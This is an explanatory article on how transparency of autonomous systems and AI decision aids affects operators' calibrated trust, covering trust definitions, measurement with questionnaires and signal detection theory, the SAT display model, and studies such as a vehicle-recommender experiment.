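# Transparency of autonomous systems to teammates and outside observers, and its role in calibrated trust

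## Trust in autonomous systems, and what transparency and explanation mean

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes some decisions by itself, under authority that people have delegated to it. Its transparency is the degree to which a given audience can see its state, its reasoning and the actions it is about to take. Research on transparency began with cockpits, control rooms and military decision aids, and now includes AI models that plan and act through software. Much of this research is about whether people who can see more of a system will rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Accident investigators, regulators and members of the public also have to judge the system, though they never operate it and usually have much less information about it.

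A small example shows most of the difficulties. An operator controls two uncrewed vehicles, an aircraft and a boat, and must send one to search a stretch of coast. A decision aid compares how soon each would arrive, how easily an outsider could spot it and how much fuel it would burn. It adjusts these figures for the weather along each route and recommends the aircraft. The operator has 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or send the boat instead. A ground vehicle already on the shore must coordinate its search with whichever vehicle comes. If the search fails, an investigator may ask months later why the aircraft was sent.

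The aid is sometimes wrong. Suppose its calculation for this mission leaves out a band of rain, so the aircraft will arrive late and the boat was the better choice. This example is adapted from a laboratory task in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), with the ground vehicle and the investigator added. In the original task, 131 students each worked through 200 missions with a recommender that was right 75% of the time.

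### Trust, reliance and calibration

People use "trust" for both a feeling and an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition much later work adopts, treats trust as a feeling. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will further that person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Both conditions matter, because an operator who could check a machine's arithmetic at a glance, or who had nothing at stake, would not need to trust it.

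Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the advice or leaving the system to act. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain borrowed from social psychology, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes feed intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator who distrusts the aid may accept its advice anyway because three other missions are waiting. Another may trust it but still work by hand because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A trust questionnaire and a log of accepted recommendations can therefore give different results even when neither is faulty. The organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used definition. It treats trust as an intention, one step closer to behaviour than an attitude, so studies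 that adopt it measure something slightly different.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, not the person. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), a scale for judging spacecraft autonomy, defines it as the system's real competency, given how much authority it holds and what its actions could lead to. Trustworthiness therefore depends on the job, so the same aid might be trustworthy enough to pick a vehicle for a routine survey but not to pick one for finding someone in the water.

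People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. The usual names for the results come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on a system when it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting it when it is right. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, lays out the combinations roughly as follows.

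| | Operator accepts the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | Proper use | Disuse |
| The aid is wrong | Misuse | Proper rejection |

With three or more vehicles, the operator can also correctly reject bad advice and then pick another bad option, a failure classed simply as error.

Both failures have happened outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

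Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. But trust that matches the system's reliability only on average is of limited use. For example, an operator might know that the vehicle aid is right three times in four, and so accept three in four of its recommendations at random. Over 100 missions, this operator will accept about 56 of the 75 good recommendations and reject about 6 of the 25 bad ones, so the right vehicle goes out 62 or 63 times, compared with 75 if the operator had accepted every recommendation.

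This operator cannot tell the missions apart. Lee and See use two further terms for this ability, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether the operator trusts a particular function, or the system's capability at a particular moment, and not just the system as a whole. An operator with good resolution and specificity trusts the aid in clear weather, doubts it in rain, and perhaps trusts its fuel estimates in both. Researchers therefore measure how well people tell good advice from bad separately from how inclined they are to agree. Related terms are common, and Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) list appropriate, warranted and justified trust among the keywords of their systematic review.

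Raising trust is a poor goal in itself, partly because a design can easily do so without improving the system's advice. Lee and See describe studies in which cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust an interface more, and one in which adding detailed pictures to an aid made pilots more likely to follow it blindly. Their first recommendation to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Chen and colleagues likewise do not expect greater transparency to raise trust. For example, if a better display shows that an aid ignores rain, the operator ought to trust the aid less.

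Transparency may also mean accepting lower performance, because the most capable algorithm can be the hardest to understand. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable system would sometimes serve better because people could judge when to rely on it. They left the size of this trade-off as a research question.

### Seeing into a system and understanding it

To trust the aid on the right missions, the operator needs some information about it. Lee and See sort that information into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). For the vehicle aid, these might be its record on rainy days, how it weighs speed against fuel, and its intended use in coastal searches. Definitions of transparency mostly agree that it involves exposing this information, but disagree on whether that is enough.

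Definitions of transparency differ on whether a system must be observable or understandable. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, require the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects to be directly observable in the interface. Chen and colleagues define transparency as the quality of an interface that supports an operator's comprehension of an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning, and build a three-level display model on that definition. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and two co-authors had earlier defined it as "the understandability and predictability of the system".

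A system can be transparent in one of these two senses but not the other. If the aid printed every intermediate value in its calculation, the operator could see everything but, with only 25 seconds, would understand almost none of it. Early expert systems had a version of this problem. The medical program MYCIN could explain a conclusion by tracing the chain of rules behind it, which helped, but the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research on people working with AI, warns that such accounts tend towards "soliloquies" that give more than the listener wants or can follow. Systems that learn from data make the problem worse because they contain no readable rules to print. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) points out that even the developers often do not know which features of a situation a learned system is using.

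People can also predict a system's behavior without seeing how it works. An operator who has watched an automated aid fail in the rain forty times knows that it is likely to fail in the rain again. Consistent with this, Lee and See report that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance, and that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large, constant one.

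Some authors deliberately merge the two senses. In their trust scale, Hobbs and colleagues replace "transparency", which they find too technical, with "understandability", and ask whether a system's performance is understandable to its designer, then to a tester and finally to its operators. This is sensible for a checklist but causes trouble in research, because if transparency means understanding, the claim that transparency helps people understand a system is true by definition and cannot be tested by experiment. It is safer to define transparency as what an audience can see, and to treat understanding as a possible result.

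A third usage means nearly the opposite. In teleoperation and computer networking, engineers call a technology transparent when it works so smoothly that the user does not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing-through" transparency, as opposed to "seeing-into". Their example is MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed. They interpret emails between MCAS's developers and the regulator as showing that keeping the function invisible to pilots was an intentional design choice. They prefer the word "apparency" for seeing into a system, but the term has not caught on.

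### Live displays and explanations

Even if the operator can see and understand the aid's reasoning, it matters when they get that information, and the National Academies base their main distinction on this timing. *Display transparency*, or more plainly a live display, gives a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. *Explainability*, or explanation, provides information "in a backward-looking manner" about the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation.

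The committee's reasoning is based on two ideas from psychology, situation awareness and mental models. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on. Endsley's standard definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the operator perceives rain on the aircraft's route, comprehends that rain slows the aircraft, and projects that the boat will arrive first. A mental model is the operator's longer-lasting, general idea of how the aid works, including what tends to go wrong with it. It guides where the operator looks and how they interpret what they find.

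A live display improves situation awareness directly, while an explanation mostly improves the mental model, which then improves situation awareness on a later occasion. The National Academies argue that when time is short, people cannot absorb an extended explanation, so they base the decision on the live display and the explanation helps them next time. When there is time to read, both can affect the decision at hand. The committee labels this as its opinion, not an experimental result. It is consistent with the example, since an account of how the aid handles weather is useful to study after the mission but almost useless with ten seconds left to decide.

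A mental model is useful only while it is accurate, and learning systems make it harder to keep accurate. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, notes that developers may update such systems daily, weekly or monthly, so designers "can't just train once and be done" with users. The National Academies conclude that operators will need more of both kinds of information to compensate for inevitable deficiencies in their mental models. They also record a dissent from Christopher Miller, who argues that people doing demanding military work will be too overloaded to evaluate a system while it runs, so transparency has to come beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee calls for research on which information to provide at which time.

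Transparency and explanation overlap more than their definitions suggest. Endsley's list of what an operator needs to understand in real time includes "Why is it doing that?", and the display model of Chen and colleagues includes the agent's reasoning. An operator who reads "aircraft chosen: arrives 12 minutes sooner" on a screen gets a reason before deciding. Many authors therefore treat explanation as one form of transparency. The National Academies place both under "system transparency", and the IEEE engineering association's draft standard on transparency, P7001, as Skraaning and colleagues describe it, is largely about showing why a system made a particular decision. The two still differ in timing and use, since a live display informs a decision that is still open, while an explanation usually accounts for one the system has already made.

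### Teammates and outside observers

So far only the operator has looked at the aid. The ground vehicle and the investigator have different jobs, so a display that suits the operator would serve them badly.

The operator has to know, before the 25 seconds are up, whether the advice holds for this particular mission. To judge that, the operator needs only a few facts, namely which weather conditions went into the calculation, how narrowly the aircraft was favored over the boat, and when each should arrive. Once the aircraft is on its way, the operator needs to know whether it is keeping to the plan and whether to step in. The National Academies describe this need more generally as team situation awareness, which exists when every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. For example, the person choosing the vehicle needs to know about the rain, even if someone else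 on the team already does. Showing everyone everything produces overload, and members need a common picture only of the goals and tasks they share.

The ground vehicle is also a teammate, but as a machine it needs information in a form that software can process: which vehicle is coming, its route and arrival time, the strip of shore it will cover, and prompt notice of any change. The reasons behind the choice are of little use to it unless they help predict something, such as the aircraft having to leave early for lack of fuel. The National Academies expect machine teammates to need models of the shared task, their teammates' condition and their own limits, and warn that people and machines start from different sensors and can easily form mismatched pictures of the situation. There is much less research on transparency to machine teammates. The committee lists as an open question whether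 a machine performs better when it tracks its human partner's state, and Hobbs and colleagues exclude trust between machines from their scale.

Outside observers judge the system without sharing its task. Skraaning and colleagues, writing about nuclear plants, say that operators need *comprehensibility*, to understand and predict what the automation does, while licence holders and regulators need *traceability*, to find out how and why a failure happened and prevent another. For the vehicle aid, traceability requires a stored record of the weather data it received, the software version it was running, the weights on speed and fuel, what the screen showed, and what the operator did. Investigators cannot consult a live display afterwards unless it was recorded. Rerunning the mission on the current version of the aid may not help either, if its developers have changed it since.

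The P7001 working group distinguishes five audiences for transparency: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and the wider public. A walker on the beach who sees a low-flying aircraft is a member of the wider public. The walker has no screen or log to check, and wants to know right now whether the aircraft is about to come any lower.

The definition of trust fits these people unevenly. The walker is vulnerable but never chose to rely on anything, so the walker has no advice to misuse or disuse. The investigator does not depend on the aid, and for Lee and See trust is not a consideration without that dependence. The investigator needs evidence about how trustworthy the aid was for this job and whether the operator's trust was reasonable given what was on the screen. If the rain was missing from both the display and the calculation, accepting the aircraft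 was misuse under the definition, but hardly the operator's fault.

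## How calibrated trust is measured, and whether transparency can stand in for it

To judge whether an operator's trust in an aid was reasonable, researchers ask how far the operator trusted it, count how often the operator accepted its advice, or check whether the advice was right each time the operator accepted it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 65 papers published between 2012 and mid-2022. About 40% compared people's stated trust with what the system could do, about 26% used behaviour and about 20% used both. The rest offered frameworks or models without a user study.

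### Asking people and watching them

The most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reports that they built it from clusters of trust-related words. Seven of its 12 items express trust, such as "I can trust the system", and five express distrust. Ratings on the two sets were strongly negatively correlated, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of a single dimension. Many later researchers therefore reverse the five distrust scores and average all 12 into a single number.

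That average may hide distrust that exists alongside trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and then fill in the scale. A model with a single dimension from distrust to trust fitted the answers poorly, while a model with two separate dimensions fitted acceptably. An operator who happily relies on the vehicle aid's fuel estimates but is alarmed by how it handles weather could score high on both, and the average would wrongly suggest moderate trust. Scharowski and colleagues recommend measuring trust and distrust separately. They also cite an estimate that more than half of publications reword the items of such questionnaires, and few researchers then check that the new version still measures the same thing.

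Even a sound trust score has to be compared with the system's trustworthiness to measure calibration. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust in AI-based systems, subtracts an estimate of the system's trustworthiness from an estimate of the person's trust. If the difference exceeds a chosen threshold, the person over-trusts the system when it is positive and under-trusts it when it is negative. This works only if both estimates use the same scale, and Mehrotra and colleagues think questionnaire scores are difficult to match to performance levels. For example, nobody has established that five out of seven is the correct trust rating for an aid that is right 75% of the time.

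Experimenters often get around this by varying the system's reliability. In one study from the review, people worked with aids that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and the researchers checked whether trust rose with reliability. This shows whether trust moves in the right direction, but trust could do so and still be far too low at every level. A single rating also covers the whole system, so it can't show whether an operator doubted the aid on the rainy missions in particular. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) objects that much research still uses one global rating, although calibration is a relation between trust and performance.

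A log of accepted recommendations covers each mission but doesn't record why the operator accepted them. A busy operator may accept advice without trusting it, and one who had already decided to send the aircraft may accept advice to send it without relying on that advice. Some experimenters therefore ask for a decision before showing the advice and count how often people switch.

To judge whether reliance was appropriate, researchers have to check whether the advice was right. One definition in the review takes appropriate trust to be the fraction of tasks in which people used correct predictions and ignored wrong ones, which is the accuracy of their final decisions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. A reported improvement in "trust calibration"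 may therefore be evidence only of a change in behaviour, not in attitude. Researchers also need a known right answer, which they can arrange in a laboratory, but after a real search people may never learn how the boat would have performed.

### Telling good advice from bad

Another weakness of accuracy is that it mixes up how well people judge advice with how willing they are to take it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise, separates the two. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

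For advice, the theory works as follows. Each recommendation leaves the operator with some impression of how good it is. Correct recommendations make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. The operator accepts whatever falls above a certain threshold. Let H be the hit rate, the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and F the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is then 1 − F. Two formulas follow, on the assumption that both kinds of impression have a bell-shaped spread of equal width:

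d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.9) is 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the operator's average impressions of correct and wrong advice, and is zero for someone who cannot tell them apart. Response bias, c, is the position of the operator's threshold for accepting advice. A negative c means that the operator leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means a leaning towards rejecting it. The operator who accepts three recommendations in four at random has a d′ of 0 and a c of −0.67.

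The following numbers are invented. The aid is right 75% of the time. There are only two vehicles, so rejecting wrong advice always means sending the right vehicle.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator without a display | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Operator with a display | 90% | 50% | 80% | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Operator who merely becomes more agreeable | 90% | 33% | 76% | 0.84 | −0.86 |
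| Operator who always accepts | 100% | 0% | 75% | undefined | undefined |

The display raises accuracy by 7.5 points and improves d′, so it helps the operator tell good advice from bad. Over 100 missions, disuse falls from 15 cases to 7.5, but misuse stays at 12.5 because the operator catches wrong advice no more often than before. If the display was meant to stop people following bad recommendations, it has failed, and accuracy and d′ alone would not show this. It is therefore worth reporting the hit rate and the correct rejection rate as well, as some experimenters do when they test live displays.

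The last two rows show that a small gain in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Without a display, the operator is less accurate than someone who accepts all the advice unread. Most of the advice is good, so accepting more of it is enough to raise accuracy to 76%. But at a d′ of 0.84, even the best threshold (a c of about −1.3) gives an accuracy of only about 76.5%, so the operator could reach 80% only by judging the advice better.

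The best threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which uses the same formulas to score how well people check AI-assisted work, treats over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. If accepting wrong advice does three times as much harm as rejecting correct advice, the best c is 0. Always accepting was more accurate than the operator without a display, but it now does the most harm. With each wrongful rejection counted as one unit, it does 75 units of harm per 100 missions, compared with 52.5 for the operator without a display and 45 with one.

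If an operator rejects all ten of the wrong recommendations in a session, F is 0 and z(F) is infinite. A common correction adds a half to the count and one to the total, which makes F 0.5/11, or about 0.05. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reverses the labels used here, calling an error that the person catches a "hit". This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c.

Real advice-takers differ from the invented operator. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people initially disagreed with the AI, so that accepting its advice meant changing their minds, they adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c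 of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and leaned strongly towards ignoring both. These figures cover only disagreements, which makes people seem more stubborn than a log of all accepted advice would, so the two kinds of figure should not be compared directly. In the datasets that included explanations of the AI's advice, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination.

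### Transparency as an indicator of trust

Measuring whether trust is calibrated takes many trials with known answers, which the developers of a new spacecraft or weapon may not have. Transparency may be easier to check, and some proposals for trusted autonomy include the transparency of a system's decision-making, along with its performance and security, in their measures of trust. About 52% of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed tried to make trust appropriate by making the system more transparent. They took this as a sign of a common assumption that transparency helps people decide when to trust a system.

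Hobbs and colleagues build this idea into a nine-level trust scale for spacecraft autonomy, using "understandable", meaning traceable and logical, instead of "transparent".

| Level | Who judges | What that person or group must find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Designer | The concept's performance is acceptable |
| 2 | Designer | Its performance on the task is understandable |
| 3 | Tester | Its performance is acceptable and understandable |
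| 4 | Tester | The same, across several task conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | Its performance is acceptable and understandable in a simulation |
| 6 | Operator | The same, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Operator | The same, in the operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | The same, across several task conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
| 9 | The whole community of operators | Everyone accepts and understands its performance across such conditions |

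The scale rightly does not count the designer's confidence as the operator's. At levels 4, 8 and 9, it also requires people to watch the system in conditions where it is likely to fail, which is how an operator would learn to doubt the vehicle aid in rain. But the scale sets no threshold for "acceptable" or "understandable", and nobody has to show that they can predict a failure or reject bad advice. Hobbs and colleagues expect the criteria to need more research.

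Their own worked example also leaves understanding, half of the test, out of its trust levels. It follows a hypothetical neural network that learns to dock one spacecraft with another. The only criterion at each trust level is whether performance seems reasonable, as expected or acceptable, and at level 9 operators universally accept the system and request it. By these levels, a network could reach the top without anyone knowing how it works. The example covers understanding on a separate scale for technical readiness, where the interface at level 5 lets operators understand the network's behaviour, its reasons and its safety limits.

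People may not trust a system even when they understand it. An operator who learns from a clear display that the aid ignores rain understands the aid better and has good reason to trust it less. People may also reject a system after a single failure, even if they understand how it works. Hobbs and colleagues describe a pilot who expected pilots to switch the automation off after it made one mistake.

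People's trust in a system also doesn't show that the system deserves it. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which a robot guided people through a virtual building, made navigation errors, and later offered to lead them to an emergency exit. An explanation or apology immediately after the error had no effect on trust. It restored trust completely when given just before people chose whether to follow the robot, even though the robot was no better at finding an exit.

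It is also a mistake to infer that a system deserves trust because it is understandable. A program that always recommends the aircraft is easy to understand, but it is useless when the boat is faster. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this mistake by plotting trust and technical readiness on separate axes. High trust in an unready system is over-confidence, and low trust in a ready one is under-confidence. This is a kind of calibration, but only for the system as a whole, so it cannot identify the missions on which an operator should reject the system's recommendation.

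Transparency can make it easier to find out whether a system deserves trust. Lyons and colleagues propose using it this way, with different requirements for each role. A designer should be able to trace the system's behaviour back to its code, a tester should be able to trace changes in sensor data to changes in the environment, and a user should be able to follow the logic and see why errors might occur. A tester with that access could discover that the vehicle aid leaves out rain before anyone flew it in the rain. The discovery would lower the estimate of the aid's trustworthiness, even though the aid had proved very transparent. A score that added points for transparency would obscure that drop. It is better to grade transparency on its own, as the IEEE's P7001 standard does with levels for each audience, and to measure trust and competence separately.

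### Whether a track record is enough

An operator could also judge an aid by its record alone, without seeing how it works. The argument is that the operator needs to know whether the advice is right, not how the aid produced it. Results from many missions are direct evidence of that, while an account of the aid's workings helps only if the operator can interpret it, and it can be misleading or too complex to follow. If the aid has a long record of success at the job, then the operator should trust it to the degree that the record supports, and transparency adds nothing essential.

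Space missions offer some support for this. In 2009, NASA introduced AEGIS, software that chooses targets for a rover's scientific instruments, on the Mars rover *Opportunity*, almost six years after the rover landed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the operators let the software carry out more and more of the planning steps before they allowed it to act on its choices. AEGIS later went into routine use on *Curiosity* and became part of *Perseverance*'s primary mission. The operators gained confidence mainly by seeing the software choose well, but they could check its choices in advance only because it showed them what it was about to do, which is a modest form of transparency.

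The argument for relying on track records is weakest when the present case may differ from past ones. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, give the example of an agent that scored 99% in testing. Its user cannot tell from that figure whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the agent gets wrong, or even whether it resembles the test cases. They count past performance as one of seven kinds of information that can help a person decide whether to trust an agent, alongside such things as the agent's reasons and its uncertainty. A track record need not be a single number, however. The aid could report that it was right in four of ten similar missions, and a separate record for rainy days would expose its fault without showing how it calculates. But someone must first have suspected that rain mattered and recorded it, whereas a person who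 looked at the aid's inputs would see at once that rain was missing.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out from a track record. If 300 similar, independent missions pass without a failure, the record rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million flawless missions, which spacecraft will never accumulate. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers cannot fully reproduce space conditions on the ground, and that mistakes during tests in orbit can cause collisions and debris. Lyons and colleagues quote a 2012 US Defense Science Board report that expected exhaustive software testing to become prohibitively expensive because of the growth of code and the unpredictability of many algorithms.

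A system's track record also describes only the version that produced it. Lyons and colleagues explain that aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, which adaptive software does not do. Under one readiness scale for machine learning, summarised by Hobbs and colleagues, a fully deployed system drops from level 9 to level 7 after any change. It keeps some credit for its old record but has to qualify for the higher levels again.

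These objections show that a record can be insufficient, but not that seeing inside the system would fill the gap. Lyons and colleagues concede that the most promising kinds of model, such as neural networks, are the hardest to understand. In addition to transparency, they want scenario-based training that shows operators how the system behaves under difficult conditions, such as poor communications. Automatic safety checks are another partial remedy, and they require little understanding of the system's reasoning. *Curiosity*'s software checks the rover's condition eight times a second while it drives, and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far. Such checks reduce the damage from a bad decision, provided that engineers know in advance which limits matter and that stopping is safe.

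### Calibration within a human-AI team

A theoretical result in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes it clearer how detailed an operator's knowledge of the system would have to be. The paper uses "calibrated" in its statistical sense, for predictions rather than trust. A forecaster who gives every mission in a group a 70% chance of success is calibrated for that group if 70% of those missions succeed. The groups can be broad or narrow. A forecaster who treats all missions as one group can be calibrated by always quoting the overall success rate, while one who is calibrated on every distinguishable case predicts as well as the available information allows.

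They first consider delegation, in which a separate program, the *rejector*, passes each case either to the AI model or to a person. Let x be the information that the system has about a case. To make the fewest errors, the rejector should choose the person whenever

P(person is right | x) > the model's confidence in its best answer.

The rejector has to estimate the left-hand side. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a rejector whose estimates are calibrated on some set of groups makes the fewest possible errors if and only if those groups separate the cases where the person is better from the cases where the model is better. Knowing how good each of them is on average is therefore not enough. The finer the person's expertise, the finer the groups must be. In the extreme, the rejector would need to capture so much of what the person knows that the person might become unnecessary.

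The result has a limit when the person uses information that the system lacks. Suppose, in another example, that the aid is right 75% of the time. On a quarter of missions, a lifeguard phones the operator with a report, and the operator is then right 95% of the time. On the others, the operator is right 60% of the time. The rejector has no record of the calls, so it can use only the operator's average of about 69%, and it gives every mission to the aid. With a record of the calls, it would be right 80% of the time instead of 75%. Refining its groups cannot recover the difference, because nothing in x distinguishes the missions with a call.

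An operator who decides whether to accept a recommendation is doing the rejector's job, but also knows about the phone call. The theorem does not cover this arrangement, but it suggests that the operator needs enough information about the aid to tell on which missions its recommendation is better than their own judgement. A well-calibrated confidence score may not provide that information. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people tended to do better with confidence scores skewed towards over- or under-confidence, and another in which scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. One theoretical explanation is that the scores do not account for what the person knows separately.

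When the person has a lot of private information, Nalisnick and colleagues favour combining both predictions over delegating to one side. Combining also has a drawback, because the methods they study receive only the person's choice, such as "boat", and not how sure the person was. The combined prediction therefore generally loses the person's calibration, though it can keep the model's. The proofs assume that the person and the model are both calibrated, which is hard to verify in practice. Experiments on image classification support part of the analysis of combined predictions, but only small simulations support the other results, including those on delegation.

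A simpler way to combine human and AI judgements doesn't require calibrated trust in individual recommendations. Berger and colleagues used their ten datasets to simulate a procedure in which a person and an AI decide independently, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time, about twice the rate at which people given the advice changed their minds. The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it is worse at stopping the AI's mistakes. Tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers in only 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who saw the advice. It therefore suits tasks where the AI is usually right and its errors are no more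 serious than a person's.

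## Live displays of an agent's state, reasoning and forecasts

An operator who works alone has no second person to break a tie, so the display must show anything that helps tell good advice from bad before the operator decides. Designers most often choose what to show using the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. An "agent" here is any software or robot that chooses actions towards a goal, such as the vehicle aid. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments in safety-critical fields and found that eight had used SAT to design their displays.

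### What each level puts on the screen

Level 1 of the model covers the agent's current actions and goals, level 2 its reasoning, and level 3 its forecast of what will happen. The vehicle aid's screen might show these levels as follows, using figures invented for this example.

| Level | What it covers | On the vehicle aid's screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Send the aircraft", its planned route, and the weights on speed, visibility and fuel |
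| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints the agent considered | Which vehicle the aid rates as better on each measure, and which weather conditions it counted |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, chance of success and uncertainty | Aircraft arrives in 18 minutes and boat in 30, each give or take 3 |

Suppose that rain will slow the aircraft by 20 minutes and the aid has left it out. Level 1 looks the same as on any other mission. At Level 2, the operator can detect the error only by noticing that the map has a rain symbol but the list of conditions used by the aid doesn't include rain. Level 3 could make matters worse because its precise forecast, a margin of three minutes, also omits the rain and is therefore wrong.

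Chen and colleagues suggest that when time is short, the operator may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its projected outcome (level 3). Leaving out the reasoning (level 2) would be a bad choice for the rain mission, because only that level reveals the mistake. The 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed don't show whether it is a good choice in general, because the researchers always added information cumulatively and never tested a forecast without the reasoning under it.

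The levels can be shown with symbols instead of text. Some of the reviewed experiments used a robot that accompanies an infantry squad and has a display made up mostly of icons. A battery symbol represented the robot's state, and a number on the map marked its next waypoint. A clock showed that its current priority was saving time, a red box beside the clock meant that it expected to lose time, and a pale red border marked an event about which it was uncertain.

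### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

The best-known evidence for the model is *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants defended a military base with uncrewed land, air and sea vehicles, and an agent proposed plans for them to accept or reject. With more transparent displays, they used the agent more accurately, without taking longer to decide or finding the work harder. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that people in similar experiments accepted more of an agent's correct proposals and rejected more of its wrong ones when displays were more transparent.

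Later experiments have not reliably repeated the improvement in rejecting wrong proposals. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, reports the most detailed of these experiments, which is also the source of the vehicle-aid example. Each student completed 100 missions with a simple display and 100 with a rich one, in varying order. The recommender was right 75% of the time, and students learned after each mission whether it had been correct. They could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

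The simple display, roughly level 1, was a table in which a taller row meant that the recommender gave that measure more weight. The rich display, roughly all three levels, also marked the better vehicle on each measure and added three bar graphs. Each bar showed the recommender's score for one vehicle, with a symbol above it for every weather or terrain condition the recommender had counted and the amount that condition had added or subtracted. If the recommender had missed the rain, the graph had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the graph showed the wrong number. A student could therefore see every mistake by comparing the graph with the map and the alerts.

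| | Simple display | Rich display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Response bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, rated 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, rated 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Usability, scored 0 to 100 | 58 | 61 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one in rejecting wrong advice. Combined, the hit and rejection rates imply that the students chose correctly in about 82.5% of missions with the simple display and 86.5% with the rich one. In 20 earlier practice missions without a recommender, they chose the right vehicle about 83% of the time, taking about 14 seconds per choice. The comparison is rough because the practice came first, but it suggests that the recommender with the simple display saved time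 without improving accuracy.

The rich display still did not calibrate trust. Calibrated trust should drop on missions where the advice is wrong, but the students accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations with either display. Their stated trust rose even though the recommender was no more reliable. That rise might be an improvement if they had trusted it too little before, and they had been rejecting 14% of its good advice.

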